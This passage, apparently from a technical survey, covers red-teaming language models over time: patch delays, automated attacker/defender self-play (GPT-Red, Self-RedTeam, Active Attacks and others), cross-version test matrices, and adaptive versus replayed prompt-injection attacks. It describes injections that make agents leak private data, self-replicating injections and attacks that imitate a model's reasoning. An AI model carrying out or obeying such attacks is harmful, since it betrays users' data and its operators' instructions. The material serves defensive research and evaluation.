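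| Strategy | Updates installed | Chance of compromise if attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Every update, at once | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every update, one month late | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only after a published flaw, one month late | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every update, three months late | 350 | 72–75% |
| Only after a published flaw, three months late | 44 | 74–76% |

The lower figure in each range assumes that when an update and an attack fall in the same month, the update comes first. On that assumption, the odds of compromise are 4.9 times as high with a one-month delay as with immediate updates, and 9.1 times as high with a three-month delay. If the attack comes first, immediate updating does little better than waiting a month. The data give only the month of each event, so they can't show how much a company gains by patching in a day instead of a week.

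Selective patching appears to work well for a company that can't keep up with every release. A company that installed only updates that followed a published flaw made about 12% as many updates and faced nearly the same risk. Di Tizio and colleagues suggest this is because new versions contain new code, which may have new flaws, and a company that installs each version late gives attackers time to find them.

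New releases of AI models can also introduce weaknesses, as Anthropic's and Google's seem to have done, so a defender should ship a security fix separately where possible instead of holding it for the next model.

*Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) draws a stronger conclusion from this kind of evidence, arguing that updates are not the way to get more security because the uncertainty ranges for different strategies overlap when companies delay by a month. But that comparison is mostly between late strategies. If updates arrive before attacks within a month, immediate updating is clearly better, and a seven-month delay raises the chance of compromise to about 86%.

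In these data, the delay comes from companies that wait to install updates, often because they need to check that nothing else breaks. An AI provider that hosts its own model can update every customer at once, so most of its delay comes from producing and testing the patch. A provider that lets people download its model can't make them replace their copies, so it also has to wait for them to update.

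Producing the fix can also take a long time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives software vendors 120 days to fix a reported flaw. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians are close to the limit, so the deadline may influence the pace as much as the difficulty of the work does. A red team and a defender who want faster fixes could start by agreeing on a shorter deadline.

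Attackers move faster once a flaw is public. Among flaws added to a list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their public record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days in each year from 2022 to 2026. An AI company should therefore patch a jailbreak before publishing its details.

More reports do not necessarily lead to more fixes. According to *SoK*, most of the flaws that researchers report to software owners in bulk remain unfixed, although the programmes differ in too many ways to blame bulk reporting alone. An automated red team could likewise report more flaws than a defender can handle. Grouping its findings by cause before reporting them would help, since one patch may fix dozens with the same cause.

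### A live system and a frozen copy

An AI company can avoid part of the trade-off between exposure and information by keeping two versions of its system. It patches the live system as soon as a fix is ready, and it gives the red team a copy that is frozen for, say, four weeks. When an attack succeeds on the copy, the team tries it on the live system. If it works there too, the company patches the live system but not the copy.

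In the running example, the team could use 80 of its weekly probes on the copy and 20 on the live system. After four weeks, each family would have 80 probes on the copy, which gives a standard error of about 0.055 if the true rate is 0.40. The 20 weekly probes on the live system could check two new patches with ten probes each.

No outsider can reach the copy. An attack family that the company has patched on the live system will still succeed on the copy, so a report based only on the copy would overstate the danger from known attacks. It would also miss any weaknesses that the new patches create, individually or together. Repeating some of the copy's tests on the live system at the end of the four weeks would reveal the larger changes, and saving each copy would provide the defender versions for a cross-version matrix.

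A frozen copy also can't show how the defender reacts to an attacker over time. Its filters don't retrain on the team's traffic, no reviewer becomes suspicious, and nobody bans an account. Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately. Their main red team keeps its accounts but learns when it would have lost them, while another team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If a jailbreak takes ten hours to find and would have led to four bans, and each new account takes three hours to get, the developer records 22 hours. The same method could work for other reactions that delay attackers by a measurable amount, but it would miss attackers who change their methods after a ban.

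The company should replace the copy after every major release, even if the team hasn't finished measuring the old one. In the running example, tests on a copy frozen in week 5 would still show a success rate of 0.10 for family D in week 8, when outsiders would be succeeding with it half the time.

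## Training attackers and defenders together

A human red team may need a week for one turn of the attack-and-patch loop. Language models can go through it hundreds of times in an afternoon. In the training game built by Liu and colleagues, a model attacks, defends and updates 200 times in two to four hours. This is self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself or against opponents that are learning too. One turn has four steps:

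1. Sample a scenario, such as an agent that reads email, and give the attacker a goal, such as making the agent leak a password.
2. Let the attacker write an attack and the defender respond to it.
3. Score both sides with a judge.
4. Update both by reinforcement learning, so that each becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

The patch is usually an update to the defender's weights. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps both models fixed and has the defending model patch the system around them. On ten known vulnerabilities in a pharmacy management program, the defence success rate reached 90% after five rounds. On jailbreaks, where the defender rewrote a filter's rules, the rate reached only 45%. In a comparison system whose agents cooperated, the defender stopped up to 60% of the software attacks only by breaking the program. The attacker's precise reports seem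 to have prevented such breakage in *RvB*.

### Cycling, forgetting and collapse

These four steps don't guarantee that either side improves overall. Suppose each update hardens the defender only against the attack family used last and undoes the previous update. The attacker can then alternate between A and B. The success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.06 in one round and from 0.40 to 0.04 in the next. Every update looks like a tenfold improvement, but the defender is no safer after 100 updates than after two. The attacker also never tries C, so the defender never hardens against it.

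This cycle depends on the defender forgetting. If it kept its protection against A while learning to resist B, the attacker would have to move on to C. An attacker can forget too if it trains only against the newest defender, and may lose tactics that would work against an older model or a future model with the same weakness.

An attacker rewarded for successful attacks can also end up using only one tactic, in which case the defender learns almost nothing about the others.

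### Double oracle

The standard remedy in game theory is to keep the old opponents. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed in 2003, gives each side a growing pool of strategies and repeats three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the game in which each side may use only its pool. At an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own mix of strategies.
2. Find each side's best response to the other's mix, out of all possible strategies.
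3. Add these best responses to the pools, or stop if neither side has a better strategy than those it already uses.

The table applies this to the defender who can harden one family at a time.

| Round | Attacks in the pool | Families the defender can harden | Success rate at equilibrium | Strategy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.06 | Attack B |
| 2 | A, B | A | 0.40 | Harden B |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | 0.26 | Attack C |
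| 4 | A, B, C | A, B | 0.30 | Harden C |
| 5 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 0.28 | None |

In round 3, the defender hardens A about 62% of the time and B otherwise, which holds both attacks to a success rate of 0.26. This mix never protects against C, which succeeds at a rate of 0.30, so C joins the pool. By round 5, D's rate of 0.10 is too low for D to be worth adding. If the number of strategies is finite, the process always ends at an equilibrium of the full game, because every round except the last adds at least one new strategy.

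There are far too many possible attacks on a language model to calculate an exact best response. Researchers can use reinforcement learning to find a good response instead, but then the guarantee no longer holds. None of the main systems discussed below solves for an equilibrium, although some borrow the idea of keeping several opponents.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the largest published example of self-play for safety. Wallace and colleagues used about as much computing power for it as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Each round of their method works as follows:

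1. Sample a task, with its conversation and files, and choose a defender model.
2. Choose where the attack will go and give the attacker a goal, such as deleting a directory.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender. It sees what the defender did and how judges scored the draft, then submits a final version.
4. Check that the attack obeys the rules on what it may alter.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
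6. Reward the attacker for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.
7. Update both models on the results.

In smaller experiments with this method, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and fell as the attacker found a tactic, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. The attacker began with crude attempts to override the defender's instructions, and only later in training used more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. Defenders trained this way improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers that didn't learn.

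With only one defender, however, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a population of defenders, including models robust to different attacks. A single tactic is less likely to work on all of them, so the attacker has to look for each model's weaknesses. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to tailor them to each model.

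They also saved versions of both sides during a run and played them against one another. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved defender, old or new. This is good evidence that the attacker was not cycling or forgetting, but it comes from only one type of task. In that task, the attacker tries to make a model break its higher-priority instructions. Attackers trained alone did well against the defender they had trained against but worse against others.

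For the final run, Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used OpenAI's past models, up to and including GPT-5.5, as defenders. They then tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public injection competition, where it found far more working attacks than the human competitors had. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people. On ten data-theft tasks outside its training, GPT-Red kept finding attacks after a GPT-5.5 with the same tools but without GPT-Red's training had stalled. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

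### How much GPT-5.6 improved

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To see whether the protection would extend to stronger attacks, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack in a set worked on a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all agentic coding tasks. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks, and as many as 89%. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but many strong attacks probably still worked.

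The split is a useful test of whether training on easy attacks protects against hard ones. It is a weaker test of protection against new attack families, because GPT-Red generated the attacks in both halves.

Other tests gave better results:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out exercise using the competition scenarios | GPT-Red, with access to the model | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
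| Attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning | Saved from a specialised attacker | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Human attacks from the competition | Saved from the competition | None succeeded, after correcting one grading error |

The under-4% figure is an average across attempts, so a persistent attacker would succeed more often. If attempts were independent and each had a 4% chance, at least one of 20 would succeed about 56% of the time. Successes probably cluster in a few scenarios, which would make the 56% estimate too high. The exercise also left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

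The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is large, but it concerns one class of attacks. GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training, though none against a strong automated attacker, and GPT-5.6 differs from it in many other ways. The improvement over a more recent model is smaller. OpenAI reports a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest benchmark of direct injections, in which the user's own message carries the attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), the comparison is with GPT-5.5, released four months earlier.

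GPT-Red was trained less on images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, so the results for GPT-5.6 mainly concern prompt injection. OpenAI describes a separate effort on jailbreaks that used human experts, external testers and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues use one language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites plain requests, disguising harmful ones as innocent and making harmless ones look dangerous. The same model then answers as the defender, without seeing the reasoning behind the attack. The attacker scores if the answer is harmful or if the defender refuses a harmless request.

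They prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender will respond safely to every prompt. In the proof, an unsafe response scores −1 for the defender and any safe response, including a refusal, scores at least 0. Suppose some prompt still produces an unsafe response at equilibrium:

1. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible score. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is −1.
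2. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker.
3. The defender could therefore gain by refusing everything, so this was not an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. "Safe" means only that the judge would rate the response as safe, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that produce harmful responses the judge rates as safe.

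The proof also assumes that each prompt has only one response. Language models usually sample their responses at random, and in that case the argument shows only that the defender's average score on each prompt is at least 0. A prompt that the equilibrium attacker never uses could still sometimes produce an unsafe response, if the other responses to it scored high enough to keep the average at or above 0.

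Liu and colleagues treat the penalty for refusing harmless requests as a rule that defenders may not refuse them, and argue that the theorem still applies. But the defender in step 2 refuses everything, so it would break that rule. The proof can be repaired if some permitted defender refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one safely. However, such a defender would have to tell the two apart perfectly, which the attacker tries to prevent.

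The theorem is therefore a reason to train both sides, but not evidence that a particular trained model is safe.

### Keeping the attacker searching

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, and the attacker used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This agrees with Tava's finding that attacks stayed more varied against a defender that received updates. Training against a fixed defender does not push the attacker away from a tactic that works.

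Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, force the attacker to move on by changing both sides at intervals:

1. Train the attacker against the current defender and save the attacks that work.
2. Train the defender to refuse every saved attack.
3. Return the attacker to its original weights and clear its recent experience.
4. Repeat, for five rounds in total.

The reset matters because an attacker that has specialised in one tactic may keep trying it after it stops working. GPT-Red's training instead aimed to produce a single attacker that retains its earlier tactics. In Active Attacks, each reset erases what the attacker has learned, but its attacks stay in the saved collection. Yun and colleagues train the final defender on attacks from all the rounds so that it doesn't protect mainly against the latest ones.

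The paper compares Active Attacks with a version that trains the same attacker against a fixed defender. Both versions used a training method designed to produce varied attacks. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained on the fixed-defender version's prompts. That version's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender trained on prompts from Active Attacks. Active Attacks added only about 6% to the training time.

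The gain of more than 400-fold that Yun and colleagues report exaggerates the improvement in the attacker, because the two rates come from different defenders and their ratio combines better attacks with a better defence. The 31.28% alone shows that Active Attacks found many failures the other version had missed.

Variety stopped increasing after about five rounds. This could mean that few kinds of failure remained, or that the attacker, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, could not find the rest. Yun and colleagues also found that a common measure of variety, which compares numerical summaries of the text, rated some sets of attacks as diverse. Counting categories of harm showed that most attacks in those sets sought the same kind of harm.

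Training against a changing defender does not always stop an attacker from collapsing onto a few tactics. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that trains separate attacker and defender models, switching between them every ten steps. The attacker still settled on a narrow set of ways to frame a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published remedies that make a model's word choice less predictable. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant tactic unchanged. An attacker can vary its wording greatly without changing its tactic, so a remedy probably has to reward new tactics directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest doing this and training against a more diverse pool of defenders.

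### Keeping the two sides matched

Self-play also needs opponents of similar strength. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Once nearly every attack fails, the scores are nearly identical and contain little information about how to improve. The researchers therefore train the attacker alone before adding the defender.

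Without this first stage, attacks from WildJailbreak, a public collection, succeeded 32.1% of the time on average over three runs, up from 21.8% with it. But the runs without it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.9 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

A stronger attacker also produced a more robust defender. The defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak fell from 85.9% to 31.7% after training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and to 21.2% after training against a 14-billion-parameter one. But the defender trained against the larger attacker answered only 88.8% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, compared with 95.6% for the one trained against the smaller attacker. Part of the extra robustness may therefore come from refusing more often.

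The attacker finished well ahead in *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older system in which both sides started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained for three rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote five attacks for each of 5,000 starting prompts, and the defender answered every attack five times, for 125,000 results. The attacker then learned to prefer attacks that had worked over those that had failed, while the defender learned to prefer safe answers over harmful ones to the same attack.

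The success rate of a fixed set of test attacks fell from 62.2% to 7.0%, and the original attacker's fell from 54.9% to 3.1%. But the final attacker succeeded 74.0% of the time against the final defender. As with Gemma 3, testing on saved attacks greatly overstated the defender's robustness.

Training the defender in rounds worked better than training it once on the same data. Diao and colleagues found that attacks in the fixed test succeeded 7.0% of the time after training in rounds, compared with 26.75% when they trained the original defender once on the data from all three rounds.

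### Which systems kept finding new failures?

GPT-Red provides the strongest evidence of continued discovery. Its attackers kept improving against old and new defenders, and it has found new kinds of failure since OpenAI published its results. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed one of these failures in September 2026. In simulations, agents copied an injection into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools and plans to train future models against such attacks.

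The SEAS attacker also remained productive, though for only three rounds. Active Attacks stopped adding variety after about five rounds, while Self-RedTeam kept its attacks varied throughout a short training run. AdvGRPO's attacks remained effective but became less informative, because a defender learns little from another version of a tactic it has already seen.

The attackers also succeeded against targets they had not trained against. The success rate of SEAS's attacker against GPT-4 Turbo, which was not used in its training, rose from 16% to 66% over the three rounds. AdvGRPO's best attacker succeeded 82–93% of the time against three models it had not trained against. After training in a simulation, GPT-Red tricked a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office into selling an expensive item for 50 cents.

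### Do the gains depend on the lab's own attacker?

The evidence for the defenders is weaker, because few tests used an outside attack method that could adapt to the trained model. Self-RedTeam had the most demanding tests of this kind. Liu and colleagues ran three published attack methods against models of three sizes, before and after training. The ranges cover the three model sizes.

| Attack method | How it works | Success before training | Success after training |
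|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | Plans and adapts over several turns | 76–88% | 62–80% |
| PAIR | Rewrites a single prompt repeatedly | 22–31% | 11–19% |
| AutoDAN | Searches automatically for effective wording | 17–56% | 11–45% |

Every rate fell, so the training also protected against attacks other than the model's own. But X-Teaming, which attacks over a whole conversation, still worked most of the time. Self-RedTeam may have helped least against X-Teaming because it trained only on single prompts.

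AdvGRPO's outside tests used fixed collections of attacks. The attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that people shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker's narrow range of tactics left the defender unprepared for DAN.

SEAS also reduced attack success on two outside collections, from 24.9% to 5.1% on one and from 20.4% to 2.5% on the other. These tests share the weakness of SEAS's own fixed test, which missed failures that the final attacker could find.

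Yun and colleagues tested their defenders only against the automated methods in their comparison. The defenders resisted 99.7% of those attacks on average, but this is weak evidence that they would resist human attackers or methods that search for weaknesses in the finished defender.

These systems are also hard to rank by their published numbers. Bullwinkel and colleagues take their Self-RedTeam results from a third paper, and those results differ from the original ones. For a defender built from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Bullwinkel and colleagues list a 36.6% success rate on DAN, while Liu and colleagues report 22.2%.

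GPT-5.6's best results depend heavily on GPT-Red. GPT-Red was the attacker in the held-out exercise, and five of the six benchmarks for direct injections consist of attacks from OpenAI's automated attackers. People outside OpenAI wrote the saved human attacks, but they wrote them for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

A low success rate for GPT-Red could mean that GPT-5.6 has few weaknesses left, or that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use and would fail more often against a different attacker. GPT-Red's success against earlier models shows that it is a strong attacker, but doesn't show which explanation is right, because those models had not trained on its attacks (although some had trained on attacks from its precursors).

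One way to test the low rate would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it from a different starting model. If the new attacker also failed, the low rate would be much more convincing. Outside teams could do this with their own attackers, but they cannot study GPT-Red itself. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house because it works too well to release.

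## Measuring progress when both sides change

Suppose a red team succeeds 60% of the time in January, 50% in April and 45% in July. The system may have become slightly safer, become much safer while the team improved almost as fast, or stayed the same while the team lost its best attacker. The success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations because it depends on both the attacker and the defender, and either may have changed between measurements.

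*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity. That quantity depends on the definition of success and on a threat model, which specifies a distribution over attacks. Comparing two rates is informative about safety only if comparing the underlying quantities would be. In an attack-and-patch loop, the team changes its attacks after every patch, so the underlying quantity changes from one report to the next.

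### The cross-version matrix

A team can separate the two sides' progress by saving every version of the attacker and the defender and testing each attacker against each defender. The success rates in this cross-version matrix are invented, but its diagonal is the series above.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
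| Attacker 3 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The defender has made real but partial progress. In the last row, which holds the attacker fixed at its most capable version, the success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.45, or by about 36%. The 92% drop in the first row overstates the progress because attacker 1 uses nothing the team learned after January. Along the diagonal, the rate falls only from 0.60 to 0.45 because the attacker improves as well as the defender.

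The last row could still understate that progress. Attacker 3 was trained against defender 3, and an equally skilled attacker that had specialised in defender 1 might beat defender 1 more than 70% of the time. Taking the highest rate in each column reduces this problem, because it measures each defender against the best known attacker for that version. In this matrix, attacker 3 has the highest rate in every column, so the result is the same.

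The columns show how the attackers changed. Against defender 1, they improved only from 0.60 to 0.70, but against defender 3, from 0.05 to 0.45. They mostly learned to get around the newer defences.

Any split of the diagonal's 0.15 fall into a part due to the defender and a part due to the attacker depends on which side changes first. If the defender changes first, the rate falls by 0.55 and the better attacker then adds 0.40. If the attacker changes first, the rate rises by 0.10 and the better defender then removes 0.25. A team should publish the matrix rather than either split.

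Regressions and cycles are easy to see in a matrix. A rate that rises from left to right along a row means a later defender has lost some protection, and one that falls from top to bottom in a column means a later attacker has lost a tactic. If a defender hardens only against the last attack family used and loses its protection against the one before, an attacker that uses A would score 0.60, 0.06 and 0.60 along its row, and whole rows and columns would repeat.

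With 100 probes per cell, each rate has a standard error of up to 0.05, so the difference between 0.50 and 0.45 on the diagonal could easily be noise. Nine cells would take the team in the running example nine weeks. It would take less time if the team filled in the matrix as it went, since the third pair of versions adds only five new cells, and much less if the attacker were a model.

Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, built a matrix of this kind. They trained a guardrail for AI agents against an attacker that reads the guardrail's message whenever the guardrail blocks something. Both sides keep written lists of lessons, which a language model revises after each round, and their weights never change. After four updates to each side, they tested every attacker version against every guardrail version. Averaged over the attackers, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% against the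 first guardrail to 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two, and the last two updates changed it little. Every new attacker did better against the current guardrail, but no attacker was the best against all guardrail versions. A team that had kept only its latest attacker would therefore have missed some weaknesses. These tests reused the 65 training tasks, so they show how training went rather than how the guardrail would do on other tasks.

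The matrix also helped with training. Like double oracle, the method solves the game among the saved versions to choose each side's next opponents. In a separate test, the finished guardrail let through 31.1% of attacks when trained this way, compared with 36.2% when Man and colleagues always used the latest opponent. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Old attacks and adaptive attacks

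A team can save an attacker as a model that searches again for weaknesses in each new defender, or it can save only the text of past attacks and replay them. The choice matters because only the model can produce new adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence under test.

Google DeepMind measured the difference while making Gemini more resistant to prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which an agent reads an email or calendar entry containing hidden instructions to leak private data, such as the user's passport number. The attacker cannot see the user's conversation, so a single text has to work across many conversations. Automated methods write candidate texts, test them on the model and refine the promising ones.

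DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 partly on successful attacks against Gemini 2.0. It then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks that its attack methods had tuned against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. The results were much less encouraging when the same methods searched for new attacks on Gemini 2.5. The table gives success rates for stealing passport numbers. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

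| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over rewordings | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Rewriting with a critic's advice | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adding random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training nearly eliminated one kind of attack but barely affected another on a tool it had not covered. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The replay covered more tools and types of data than the new searches, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% isn't due to adaptation alone, but the difference in scenarios is unlikely to explain most of it.

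Adaptive attacks, which are tuned against the defended model, sometimes do worse than attacks tuned against the undefended one. In an earlier experiment, Shi and colleagues added eight defences to Gemini 2.0 and tried three search methods against each. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 cases. In the other eight they did worse, perhaps because the defence gave the search confusing feedback without removing the weakness. A team should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

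Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a human competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

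The table shows some of their results for agents in a simulated workplace. The fixed attack is a standard template included with the benchmark. The search was limited to 800 queries per scenario. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with no attacker present.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed |
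|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PIGuard (a separate detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

Adaptive tests can reveal a defence's partial gains as well as expose false ones. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped that model. The search could, and it suggests that spotlighting helped somewhat, although the search's results vary a lot between runs.

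These comparisons mix the effect of adaptation with that of repeated attempts, since the search gets hundreds of tries and the template gets one. The same caution applies to the results in *FORK*, which tested two recent agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixed attacks on one benchmark succeeded 0.1–0.2% of the time, while adaptive attacks on another succeeded 66–74% of the time. The adaptive attacker had five attempts per scenario and could rewrite the user's messages. In either case, a test based only on the fixed attacks would have badly underestimated the system's vulnerability.

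### A public competition

People still find attacks that automated methods miss. Nasr and colleagues report that, on 29 scenarios attempted by both an automated search and human competitors, the search succeeded on 69% and the competitors collectively succeeded on all of them. The collective figure combines many people's efforts, however. Of the three individuals who attempted every scenario, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

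Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a separate contest, whose scenarios OpenAI later used to test GPT-Red. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer didn't reveal it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

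Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model and compared success rates by the model each attack had originally beaten and the model it was replayed against. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. How safe a strong model looks in a replay test therefore depends heavily on which models the attacks originally beat, and attacks that beat weak models will make almost any strong model look secure.

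The replay also included Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. Attacks succeeded on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap probably reflects some real improvement, but the comparison has the same weakness as the first row of the matrix, because no participant had searched for attacks on Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between how often attacks on a model succeeded and how many people attacked it, so the ranking is probably still informative. They let attackers see the full conversation and switched off vendors' extra filters where they could, so the percentages don't estimate how often real attacks succeed.

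The organisers planned to repeat the contest with new scenarios and the latest models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest had run again several times by August 2026. New rounds keep the test current, but a change in the overall rate could come from the models, the scenarios or the participants. Including one old model and a few old, unpublished scenarios in every round would help separate these causes.

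### Fixed replay as a regression test

Fixed replay is still the best way to check that an old fix works. The attacks are identical each time, so a change in the result must come from the system or from chance. Replay also takes few enough resources to run on every release. Zhang and colleagues suggest using CART's findings as regression cases for later versions.

One replay per attack isn't enough, because language models usually sample their responses at random. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. Even for some of the most robust models, the repeat rate was not much more than half. If an attack works half the time on an unchanged system, a single failure after a patch is weak evidence that the patch worked, so the team should try the attack about five times, as when it retests family D. The team should also measure the repeat rate before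 the patch, or it may credit the patch for failures that would have happened anyway.

### When the red team chooses where to look

A success rate can also change because the team has learned where to aim. In week 1 of the running example, a team that divides its probes equally among the four families will succeed 35% of the time on average. If it puts 85% of its probes on A and 5% on each of the others, it will succeed

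0.85 × 0.60 + 0.05 × (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.55

or 55% of the time, on exactly the same system. A team that starts with equal probing and then concentrates on A would report a rise from 35% to 55%, which could look like a serious regression. Every selection rule that favours successful attacks creates this bias.

The simplest remedy is to set aside a separate random sample, chosen independently of the selection rule. If the team reserves 20 of its 100 weekly probes and divides them equally among the families, it will have 80 after four weeks, with a standard error of about 0.05. The sample size is hard to choose in advance when nobody knows how common a failure is. *You Get What You Sample* (2026), which studies surveys of website vulnerabilities, recommends starting with a random 2% of cases and doubling the sample until the estimate settles and its confidence interval is narrow enough.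 For a library of 1,000 test cases, that would mean sampling 20, then 40, then 80.

The alternative is to reweight the team's existing results. Each result's weight is the target share for its attack family divided by the probability that the team chose that family. With equal shares as the target, a success on A has a weight of 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29, and a success on any other family has a weight of 0.25/0.05, or 5. From 100 probes, the team expects 51 successes on A, two on B, 1.5 on C and 0.5 on D. The weighted total is 15 + 10 + 7.5 + 2.5 = 35, which gives the same 35%. EXP3 uses this correction when it divides each reward by the probability of the choice that earned it, and Clymer and colleagues need a similar one after oversampling the cases where a patch matters.

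Reweighting is less precise than equal probing, because five probes on B carry as much weight as 85 on A. The standard error in this example is about 0.083, compared with 0.044, so the team would need more than three times as many probes to match it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same trade-off for rare failures of language models. The reweighted estimate is correct on average if the sampling can produce every kind of failure that matters, but it is very noisy when a few failures carry most of the weight.

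Reweighting cannot correct for an attack family that the team never tried. It also requires a known, non-zero probability for every choice. Thompson sampling and ε-greedy can provide these probabilities if the team records them at the time, but a UCB rule always picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, so a team that uses UCB needs the separate sample.

Both remedies require deciding what the average should represent. Weighting the four attack families equally is easy to explain, but outsiders probably don't use them equally. If the owner wants to estimate real exposure, the weights should come from logs of real attacks, and the rate will change as outsiders change their habits. Publishing a separate rate for each family avoids having to choose weights.

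### Reusing the same test

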